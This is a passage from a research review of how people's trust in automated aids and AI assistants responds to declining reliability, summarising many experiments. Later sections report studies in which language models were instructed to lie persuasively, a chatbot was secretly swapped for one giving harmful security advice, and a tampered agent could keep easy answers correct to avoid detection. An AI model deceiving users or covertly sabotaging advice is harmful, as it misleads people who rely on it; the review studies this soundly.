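A fall in trust may not change what a person does. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people used automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and worked manually otherwise. Gao and Lee use the same idea in their model, defining the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. In the worked example, a user whose self-confidence is 0.60 would keep using the agent after its 20 bad trials, because her trust has fallen only to 0.62. If she discounted old experience, her trust would be 0.38 and she would have switched to her own judgement.

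Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked both trust and compliance as each person worked through 30 problems. In one task, doctors gave an initial diagnosis from a list of a patient's symptoms, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, gave a final diagnosis, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

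Trust and compliance were more closely linked here than in the end-of-session questionnaires, probably in part because the doctors rated their trust just before the decision it was supposed to predict. This is still only a correlation, and a doctor who is weak on a set of cases may both trust the AI more and defer to it more.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways for an agent to infer a user's trust from the record of their interactions, without asking the user. Some used rules of thumb and others used models that learned from data, but none predicted the moments of low and high trust well.

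## What happens to trust and compliance when reliability falls step by step

Most of the agents in these trust experiments either made mistakes at a constant rate or failed in one short burst. Users have less to react to when an agent gets a little worse every week. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested gradual changes in reliability in three closely related studies, and trust did not simply rise and fall with reliability in any of them.

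### The Dalhousie experiments

In each study, people judged whether images made of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange. The ratio was 51:49, which made the judgement hard. An automated aid recommended an answer. There were 300 trials, in six blocks of 50. For one group, the aid was always right in the first block and became ten percentage points less reliable in each later block, falling to 50% in the last, which is no better than chance. For the other group, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% in the same steps. Every ten trials, participants used one slider to rate their trust in the aid and another to rate their confidence in their own ability.

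Rittenberg and colleagues published the first study in 2024. Ninety-eight people, mostly from a university's pool of psychology participants, saw the aid's recommendation and then saw the image for 1.2 seconds. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right. With the deteriorating aid, trust held up at first and then fell. With the improving aid, trust fell throughout and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes.

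Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, the laboratory's own summary, suggests that people who use an unreliable aid soon stop considering its recommendations and, without feedback, cannot find out that it has improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because these people's accuracy rose as the aid improved. If they had ignored the aid, its reliability would not have affected their accuracy. Practice doesn't explain the rise either, since accuracy fell in the other group.

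In a follow-up with 49 people, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% in the fourth block. Trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people credit an aid's later improvement only if it is reasonably good at the start. But in the first block, people trusted the 70% aid less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted the 50% aid, so it is hard to blame a bad first impression for what happened later in that earlier experiment. The two groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment, so they may have differed in other ways.

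Accuracy is only indirect evidence that people are using an aid. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) therefore had participants answer, see the recommendation and then answer again, to calculate the switch rate. Participants again received no feedback. The study recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and excluded everyone whose first answers were less than 56.7% correct. That left 40 people in each group. The cutoff was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, because someone who guessed throughout would pass only about 1% of the time. But it removed 42% of the sample, probably including some people who tried and couldn't see the difference, and they had the most reason to follow the aid.

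Trust did not differ between the groups or change over the blocks. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. The two groups' patterns differed significantly (p < 0.001), but neither slope was significant (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05). The data are therefore stronger evidence that the groups diverged than that either group changed.

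In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) added outcome feedback by showing another 80 Mechanical Turk workers the correct answer after every trial. Holland and Neyedli expected this to make trust follow reliability, but trust stayed flat in both groups. It was higher throughout in the group that had started with the reliable aid.

| | Rittenberg and colleagues | Holland and colleagues | Holland and Neyedli |
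|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 98, mostly students | 80 online workers | 80 online workers |
| Outcome feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Trust, deteriorating aid | Fell after a delay | Flat | Flat, higher |
| Trust, improving aid | Fell | Flat | Flat, lower |
| Switch rate | Not measured | Diverged in line with reliability | Not measured |
| Final accuracy | Followed reliability | Followed reliability | Followed reliability |

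### Following the aid without adapting to it

Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on an aid can change independently of their trust in it. If so, people's behaviour responded to something that their trust ratings did not capture. But a user who never adapts at all would produce much the same data.

A hypothetical participant gets 75% of the images right on her own. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches 60% of the time if her first answer was wrong and 45% of the time if it was right. The difference is plausible because people tend to feel less sure when they are wrong. These rates stay the same for all 300 trials.

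| Aid's reliability | Share of disagreements in which the aid is right | Her switch rate | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 56% | 85% |
| 70% | 44% | 52% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 49% | 66% |

Her switch rate falls by about two points per block, close to what Holland and colleagues measured. If the gap between her two habits were 20 points instead of 15, the rate would fall by about three points per block. As in the earlier example of a deteriorating agent, her habits stay the same while the mix of disagreements changes.

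Holland and colleagues counted switches to right and wrong answers together. They could calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of reliance from the same data to find out whether people really became more careful.

Final accuracy is even weaker evidence of adaptation. In the example, it drops from 90% to 66%, below the 75% she would have scored alone, because she keeps deferring to the aid as it becomes less reliable. If she had adapted well, she would have stopped deferring once the aid became less accurate than she was, and her accuracy would have levelled off at 75%. In all three studies, accuracy followed reliability while trust did not, which would happen if people kept using the aid about as much as before.

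### How little there was to notice

Without feedback, the main clue to the aid's reliability is how often it agrees with the user. For the user in the example, a perfect aid agrees on 75% of trials, because she is wrong on the rest. A 90% reliable aid agrees on 70%. In a block of 50 trials, that is two or three fewer agreements, which is smaller than the normal chance variation between blocks. Over the whole experiment, agreement falls only from 75% to 50% as the aid goes from perfect to useless.

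She may also misread the disagreements. If she is confident in what she sees, an aid that contradicts her on a quarter of the trials seems wrong a quarter of the time, even when it is always right. Participants in Holland and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 on average and had no way to check whether it was justified. In Rittenberg and colleagues' study, more confident people's trust changed more with the aid's reliability. They may have been better judges, or just quicker to blame the aid.

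Strickland and colleagues (2024) model how people learn an aid's reliability by repeatedly observing whether it was right. Participants in the two Dalhousie studies without feedback couldn't observe this and had only hints. But watching outcomes doesn't guarantee that people will judge a change in reliability correctly. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, reports that people watching for changes in a robot's reliability behaved differently from what the probabilities of the outcomes would predict.

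Small steps are hard to detect even with feedback. Participants saw ten trials between trust ratings. A 90% reliable aid makes one mistake in ten trials on average and an 80% reliable aid makes two, but either could easily make none or three. But in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, the deteriorating aid made no mistakes in the first 50 trials and about 25 in the last 50, and the screen showed the correct answer each time, so anyone paying attention must have noticed the overall decline.

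### Is complacency the explanation?

Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who started with a reliable aid decided it worked well, became less critical of it and then failed to notice its decline, which they call complacency. They point out that accuracy followed reliability more closely in this group than in the group that started with an unreliable one.

The steeper fall suggests that the group deferred to the aid more, though fatigue could produce the same difference. As the aid deteriorated, a user who accepted every recommendation would lose ten points of accuracy per block, while one who ignored the aid would lose none. But tired people also make more mistakes in the last blocks, which would steepen the fall with a deteriorating aid and flatten the rise with an improving one. Reliability and time always changed together in these experiments, and no group used an aid of constant reliability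 for comparison.

Even if the group did defer more, they may not have been inattentive. They also reported higher trust, and people who think well of an aid may follow it deliberately. If complacency had made people stop looking carefully at the images, their first answers should have been worse. Holland and colleagues' earlier experiment partly tests this. First answers were about as accurate in both groups (p = 0.38), and the groups did not differ in how accuracy changed over the blocks. The test is imperfect because having to answer first may keep people alert.

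Complacency also could explain only the other group's behavior, not why the group with the improving aid kept their low trust although the screen showed them that the aid had become perfect. A simpler explanation for both groups is that people formed an opinion early and stuck with it. The betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues, in which a few confident mistakes reduced people's bets for the rest of the session, is consistent with this.

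Holland and Neyedli could separate these explanations by comparing how often each group accepted wrong recommendations in blocks where both groups' aids were equally reliable, for example at 70%. They report only overall accuracy. A record of how long people looked at the feedback would help even more.

### How firm the finding of flat trust is

The statistics in the experiment with feedback are a reason for caution, because the analysis seems to have treated the six blocks from each person almost as if they came from six people. The test for the difference in trust between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of independent observations. A comparison of 80 people in two groups should have 78.

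That makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. If each person's ratings never changed, the correct test statistic would be about 4.9 instead of 28.1, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.03), so the groups probably do differ. The finding that trust stayed flat is more doubtful. People vary a lot in where they place a slider, and a test that ignores which ratings came from the same person counts that variation as noise, so it could miss a real fall of several points. Holland and colleagues' experiment without feedback compared each person with themselves, so its flat result is firmer, but those participants had little information on which to base their trust.

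All three studies also measured trust with a single question, and some participants may have left the slider where it was, as people often did in the trials that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed. Participants had little to lose. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, the most they could lose because of a bad aid was a bonus of two Canadian dollars. People have more reason to revise their opinion of an aid when the stakes are higher, such as when they are following directions out of a burning building.

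### Early and late failures

Order seems to have mattered in the Dalhousie studies, but a steady rise or fall in reliability is a clumsy way to study it. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, instead kept the total number of errors fixed and varied when they occurred. Participants steered a simulated agricultural vehicle by hand while an imperfect system warned them of obstacles, and they saw the results of their actions immediately. The system's errors occurred throughout the session, only in the first half or only in the second half. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was.

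Earlier work by Wickens and Xu, which Sanchez discusses, gives a reason to expect the opposite. They proposed a "first failure effect", in which the first mistake lowers trust and reliance more than later ones do, depending on what people have been led to expect. A failure on a system's first day would then do lasting damage to trust and reliance. *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents* (Moradinezhad and Solovey, 2021) describes a study of traffic information by Fox and Boehm-Davis that fits this prediction better. Drivers' trust and compliance held up as accuracy fell if the information was accurate at first, but both suffered if it was poor at first, even as accuracy improved.

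The findings may conflict partly because studies measure trust at different times. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust both while people operated a robot and afterwards. An early drop in the robot's reliability reduced trust at the time, but the loss did not appear in the questionnaire after the run. In general, ratings at the end of a session probably overstate the effect of recent errors, because people remember the last few minutes best.

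A bad start may also have a lasting effect because people stop using the advice. A driver who gives up on a traffic service doesn't find out whether its advice is good, just as the Cargo players who ignored the Instructor never saw that it was right. Sanchez's participants got immediate feedback, which made it harder to hold on to an outdated opinion. This explanation doesn't fit well with Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where people also got feedback but the advantage of a good start lasted for 300 trials.

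Desai and colleagues also found that trust lags behind changes in the robot's performance. In the same experiment, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust, so a trust rating would not have revealed why their behaviour changed.

An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), placed periods of low reliability at different points in a run. The robot-handling tasks were so demanding that people had to use the robot's autonomous mode. Drops in reliability affected trust, when and how often people switched between modes, and how well they thought they had done. Across all the factors measured, trust was more strongly related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator whose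 robot deteriorates may therefore blame some of the trouble on her own driving, and so lose less trust in the robot than its performance warrants.

### Failures that follow a pattern

The Dalhousie aid's mistakes followed no pattern that participants could have learned. Many real failures are systematic, which gives users a chance to recognise them. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied such failures in 60 simulated command-and-control teams, each with a human operator and two software agents. The teams detected and responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios, and the agents' recommendations were unreliable on some types of task.

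Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. The share of unreliable tasks, and whether operators knew about the agents' reliability, also affected how operators corrected bad recommendations and how well their teams performed. Fan and colleagues conclude that even a minimal basis for judging when to trust an agent helps people use it better. They describe these results as effects on trust, but they inferred trust from what operators did. An operator who corrects a bad recommendation may trust the agent as much as before but know that it gets this kind of task wrong.

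Trust also depends on how difficult the tasks are on which an aid fails. Moradinezhad and Solovey describe an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which people looked for targets with an aid that was 70% reliable overall. The aid made its mistakes on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for the other. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, misjudged its reliability and disagreed with it more often. They could see its mistakes, and may have concluded that an aid that failed on easy trials would be useless on hard ones. In the Dalhousie task, every image was difficult. An aid that fails only on hard cases can become much less reliable before people trust it less.

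### Meeting a good agent after a bad one

An agent can also seem to change when users move to a different one, as when a company replaces its software. Moradinezhad and Solovey had 35 people answer two sets of 50 general knowledge questions, each with nine possible answers. An animated face reacted as the participant moved the cursor over the answers. A cooperative agent gave its strongest nod and smile to the correct answer 80% of the time, and an uncooperative one only 20%. Each person met two agents with different faces, which were both cooperative, both uncooperative, or one of each in either order.

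People chose the answer with the strongest nod on about 41 of 50 questions with a good first agent and 14 with a bad one. With the second agent, the figures were 44 and 17. Whether the first agent had been good or bad did not significantly affect how often people followed the second, but it did affect their trust ratings. On a scale from 10 to 70, people who had met two good agents gave the second an average of 35.7. The reported averages imply that people who had met a bad agent first gave an equally good second agent about 56.

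The comparison with a bad agent raised stated trust by about 20 points but barely affected behaviour. With only nine people in each of these groups, Moradinezhad and Solovey could have missed a modest effect on behaviour, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect on the ratings. One participant, who used the good agent first, said afterwards that her opinion of it had improved only once she had used the bad one. Another saw a good agent make an early mistake, never trusted it again, and later rejected correct answers because the agent was pointing to them.

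Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, found almost the reverse. In their game, a person and an agent earned a reward only if they transcribed enough words between them. Each decided how many to do without knowing the other's choice, and the person then learned how many the agent had done. In a first game of five rounds, 98 people played with an agent that did its fair share and 102 played with one that tended to shirk. In a second game, everyone played with a new agent that predicted how much they would do and did the rest.

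After one round with the new agent, people who had met the shirker trusted the new agent slightly less than people who had not (4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.33). The difference in trust shrank as the game went on, but the difference in effort did not. In the last round, people who had met the shirker still did 58% of the work, compared with 52% for the others.

These people's behaviour stayed cautious after their stated trust had largely recovered, partly because of the new agent's design. When a person did more than half the work, the agent learned to do less, so a cautious player soon had a partner that seemed to need watching. The payoffs also favoured caution. On a ten-word task, success was worth 8.75 credits to each player and an extra word cost one credit, so doing another word was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 11 percentage points. A player could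 trust her partner quite a lot and still think the extra word worth doing. The agents gave no instructions in the game, so it is evidence about reliance, not compliance.

A bad first agent raised trust in the next one in Moradinezhad and Solovey's experiment but lowered it in Hafızoğlu and Sen's, perhaps because the ratings came at different times. Moradinezhad and Solovey asked for ratings after 50 questions with each agent, when people could compare the two directly. Hafızoğlu and Sen first asked after one round with the new agent, when most of what people knew about such agents still came from the old one. A bad experience may count against a new agent at first, then make it look good by comparison as people get to know it. Hafızoğlu and Sen's five rounds may have been too few for this second effect to appear.

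### Whether failures still lower trust

These results don't overturn the finding that people trust an agent less after they see it fail. Yang and colleagues' participants learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. In the two Dalhousie studies without feedback, people mostly didn't see the failures, so they had little reason to lose trust. The finding is therefore limited to failures that users can recognise.

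Even visible failures may not reduce trust over a longer period, because the successes between them raise it again. In Yang and colleagues' data, one failure cancelled out roughly three successes. This implies that trust would hold steady when the agent is right about 75% of the time, and would rise or fall if the agent were more or less accurate than that. An agent's accuracy could therefore decline from 100% to 80% without any loss of trust. The 75% threshold is close to Dalhousie University's figure of 70%, above which automation can usually keep some trust. It also fits the delay before trust fell in Rittenberg and colleagues' deteriorating group.

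Holland and Neyedli's result is harder to explain, because their participants saw every failure and the aid's reliability was below 75% for three blocks. With the weights used earlier, Guo and Yang's Beta model predicts that trust would fall from 0.96 after the first block to 0.50 after the last with the deteriorating aid, and rise from 0.26 to 0.50 with the improving one. Both predictions end at 0.50 because both groups had by then seen the same 225 successes and 75 failures. In the experiment, however, trust in both groups stayed roughly where it started.

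Either people's early opinions are much harder to change than the model assumes, or the ratings and the analysis missed a change. The second is a serious possibility because the statistics are doubtful. Reanalysing the existing ratings person by person would be an easy way to find out. A new experiment would need a third group with a constant 75% reliable aid, to show how much trust drifts with time alone, and separate compliance rates for right and wrong recommendations. If people accepted as many wrong recommendations in the last block as in the first while their trust fell, the problem would be that lower trust did not change their behaviour. If their trust also stayed the same, even though every mistake was shown on the screen, the problem would be in how people learn from what they see.

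## Whether users notice that a conversational assistant is unreliable

The Dalhousie aid could only recommend blue or orange. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections and compliment the user. These abilities could make an unreliable assistant easier to detect, since false claims are hard to defend without contradiction, or they could make its bad advice more convincing.

### Five conversations with an assistant

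*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. In each experiment, people first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

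Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, this was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and gave it permission to lie. Participants didn't know this, though their instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct. Each conversation could last up to five minutes, but most people stopped after about one. They then answered the question again.

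In Experiment 1, 123 students discussed questions with an assistant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The helpful assistant persuaded 95% of its students to switch answers, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%.

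Students had clearly learned something from four outcomes. But going by the record alone, a student who had practically guessed her first answer would have done best to follow the helpful assistant and ignore the unhelpful one. Most students followed the unhelpful one as well.

The 61% needs some care, because of how Jones and colleagues chose the questions. The first four were the two that the student had most confidently got right and the two that she had most confidently got wrong. The fifth was one of those she was least sure about. Average confidence was 91% on the first four and 21% on the fifth. People that unsure may change their answer without any advice, so Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance:

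$$\text{chance of switching} = \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches, and someone with no idea switches half the time. At 21% confidence, about 40% of students would have switched anyway. With the unhelpful assistant, 61% switched, which was significantly higher.

The choice of questions also explains why the unhelpful assistant became more persuasive in the fifth conversation. When it disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time in the first conversation, 35% in the fourth and 61% in the fifth. Students had probably not regained their trust in it. They felt sure of their answers to the earlier questions, but their answers to the fifth were close to guesses. The assistant also defended only wrong answers in the first four conversations, whereas in the fifth it defended the right answer with about half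 the students. The effect of an assistant's record is therefore seen by comparing the three assistants on the last question rather than the fourth question with the fifth.

The last conversation raised students' confidence from 21% to 76% but did not improve their share of right answers, which went from 51% to 47%.

### Why students needed to see the outcomes

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. By the last question, the helpful assistant had been right four times in a row and the unhelpful one wrong four times in a row, yet they persuaded nearly the same share of students, 90% and 89%. The mixed assistant persuaded 88%.

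One reason is that the experiment removed the clue users would normally have, which is how often the assistant disagrees with them. The Dalhousie aid disagreed with people more often as it got worse, but here every assistant agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. Students' own confidence didn't help either, since half of the confident answers chosen for discussion were wrong. Across the four experiments, 45% of all the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

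Students resisted false claims to some extent. In the first four conversations, the helpful assistant persuaded students who disagreed with it 83% of the time, and the unhelpful assistant did so 53% of the time. This gap was present in the first conversation, before either assistant had a record, so it probably arose because the arguments for wrong answers were weaker. But the students who had resisted were no more sceptical of the assistant on the last question.

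Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A simple calculation supports this, assuming that a student counts the assistant as right whenever she ends up agreeing with it. She would credit the helpful assistant with the two questions on which they agreed from the start and 83% of the other two, or 3.7 out of 4 (92%). She would credit the unhelpful assistant with two questions and 53% of the other two, or 3.1 out of 4 (77%). An assistant that is always wrong would then seem right about three-quarters of the time, and its apparent record would improve each time it persuaded her. A student who is right half the time should follow an adviser she believes is right 77% of the time.

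The students' ratings fit this account. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. In Experiment 1, which included feedback, the corresponding ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6.

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 dealt with this by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also compared having a conversation with seeing a fixed hint that stated the supposedly correct answer without reasons. This time the last question was the one the student had most confidently got right, with average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of overreliance.

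| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record of accuracy again affected how persuasive it was only when students got feedback. Conversations persuaded far more people than hints did, but a good record made both more persuasive, and Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of that effect. Students may have learned how often the source was right, as they would with a weather forecast, while the conversation separately made any answer more convincing. However, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the difference just reached significance on a secondary measure based on changes in confidence (p = 0.049).

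### Feedback can also raise compliance

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained, but Experiment 3 suggests that it can also be gained. Feedback lowered the unhelpful assistant's persuasion rate from 48% to 21% and raised the helpful assistant's from 38% to 67%. With about 50 students in each of these groups, an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 left little room for such an increase, because the helpful assistant already persuaded 90% of students without feedback.

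Feedback that teaches users to follow a good assistant can also make its first bad answer more damaging if it starts to deteriorate. When the assistant made its first mistake, two-thirds of the students who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. This may have been reasonable, since it had just corrected two of their most confident errors. The feedback could protect them only from the second bad answer onward.

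Feedback also has less clear effects when an agent is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. After seeing the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate, they could revise their own. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each case.

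Feedback raised the weight participants gave to the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved their predictions less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second. This was partly because feedback made people react more strongly both toward and against the advice. The share of revisions that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People tended to go against the model after its advice had misled them on an earlier case.

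When an agent is normally right four times in five, a single bad outcome is weak evidence that it has become worse. Jones and colleagues' unhelpful assistant was wrong every time, which made its unreliability unusually easy to notice. Even so, students in Experiment 1 needed several conversations to learn that it was unreliable, and they learned this incompletely.

### Mistakes and deception look alike

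After the last conversation, Jones and colleagues asked how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, students rated the unhelpful assistant 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deception, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for the helpful assistant. Students who had feedback could tell that an assistant was unreliable, but not why. GPT-4.5 was following instructions to mislead them, and it could answer the questions correctly when asked to.

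Users can't tell from outcome feedback whether an assistant lied or made a mistake, because both produce the same wrong answer. They could try to judge from the conversation. Across the experiments, the models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they defended the right one. But students had to know some physics to spot a false statement about physics. When the models defended a wrong answer, they also used less mathematics and more often began by granting that the user had a point, which seems more like politeness than a warning sign.

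In 8% of the conversations in which the models defended a wrong answer, they abandoned it, which gave users a clue that the assistant was unreliable. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, and it gave up more than half the time. GPT-5, which replaced it in Experiment 4, never gave up in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had dropped the sourdough question by then, but they think GPT-5 was also better at following its instructions. If so, users will see this clue less often as models improve.

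Students who said they had studied more physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Assistants that opened with a compliment persuaded students more often, but this is only a correlation because the compliments weren't randomly assigned.

What a user should do next depends on whether the agent is mistaken or misleading. An agent that lacks knowledge may still be dependable on easier questions. But if someone has tampered with it, a good record on easy questions should not reassure the user, because a competent saboteur would leave those answers unchanged.

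### Good records helped the model more than they helped people

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. The advisers were either helpful or mixed. The 263 people receiving advice came from an online recruitment site, and all got feedback. They didn't know whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI.

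On the last question, a helpful GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people and a mixed one persuaded 55%. Helpful human advisers persuaded 51% and mixed ones 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People noticed that the helpful humans had been wrong less often, but didn't rate them as significantly more reliable.

The most likely reason is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they were defending. They had to argue against their own first answer nearly half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback then confirmed the adviser's answer, but the explanation had given the partner little reason to expect the adviser to be right again. Because the experiment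 compares a fluent model with amateurs, it leaves open whether a physics teacher might have gained as much from a good record as GPT-5 did.

These experiments also don't test what happens when an assistant that people know well gets worse. Each assistant's accuracy stayed constant over the first four questions, so students were learning about one that had been good or bad from the start. It could depart from that record only on the fifth question, which was the last, so the experiments can't show how many bad answers students would have accepted before they adjusted. Real users may also have had hundreds of good conversations with an assistant, which would slow their adjustment according to Guo and Yang's model. Jones and colleagues didn't pay students for right answers, so they may not have tried very hard to notice the assistant's mistakes.

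### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments whose design included money. In them, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also see an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

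In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, compared with 6% and 3% with AI. In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
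| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically, with much the same effect. Study 2 also measured confidence, which among unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Since the share of right answers fell by more than half, the AI must have led people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

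Participants' decisions to answer made sense given what they believed about the AI, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, a person should answer whenever she thinks she is more likely right than wrong, so someone who is 76% confident should answer. The participants' error was to overestimate the AI's reliability. Their belief wasn't absurd, since several stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked often got most of these questions right. A person used to one of those models would have had no way to see that this one was worse.

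The mistake was expensive for this task. Judging by the figures in the table, paid participants with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost 3 to 8 cents.

When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's answer slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more questions right. The payment rule contained no information about the AI's accuracy, so some people must already have had doubts that they didn't act on until a wrong answer could cost them money. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

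### A chatbot that got worse partway through

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested an actual decline in a chatbot's reliability. They asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with help from what they described as a new cybersecurity chatbot. The five tasks were choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock. For the first three tasks each person did, the chatbot was a model the researchers had trained to give sound advice. For the last two, they secretly replaced it with one trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so each task came with good advice for some people and bad advice for others.

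Participants worked on a real Windows system, which let Lit and colleagues check what they did as well as what they said. No participant reported suspecting the deception, but their trust fell. Lit and colleagues classified participants as trusting the good chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks and the bad one in 11 of 28. Even so, they count 16 of the 30 tasks with bad advice as completed using that harmful advice. They also report that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. By either count, people followed the harmful advice in more than half of these tasks.

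Participants said they had completed about three-quarters of the tasks with each chatbot, so a company that tracked only task completion would not have noticed a difference between the chatbots.

Whether people noticed bad advice depended on what they already knew. Of the six who got bad advice about the screen lock, five distrusted it because they could see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked. Four of the six who were told to run several antivirus programs at once trusted that advice, which is wrong but sounds like extra protection. One person who had never configured a firewall before followed the bad chatbot's instructions while admitting, "I have little confidence in their correctness".

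Participants also judged the chatbot by what they could check. Both versions gave mostly accurate directions through the Windows menus, and when the directions matched the screen, people tended to trust the advice too. One participant's trust rating rose from two to three out of five after the chatbot told him to turn off the screen lock, apparently because it had correctly told him where to find the setting. An agent that becomes less reliable can therefore keep its users' trust if it stays accurate about what they can easily check.

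The study is small, and no comparison group kept the good chatbot throughout. The good chatbot also made mistakes, including advice to leave the screen unlocked for 30 minutes or more. Participants were told to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, had no internet access, and used a laptop that wasn't really theirs. These conditions probably made them more compliant than they would be at home. But an employee whose company supplies the chatbot might feel similar pressure.

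### How rarely people notice a compromised agent

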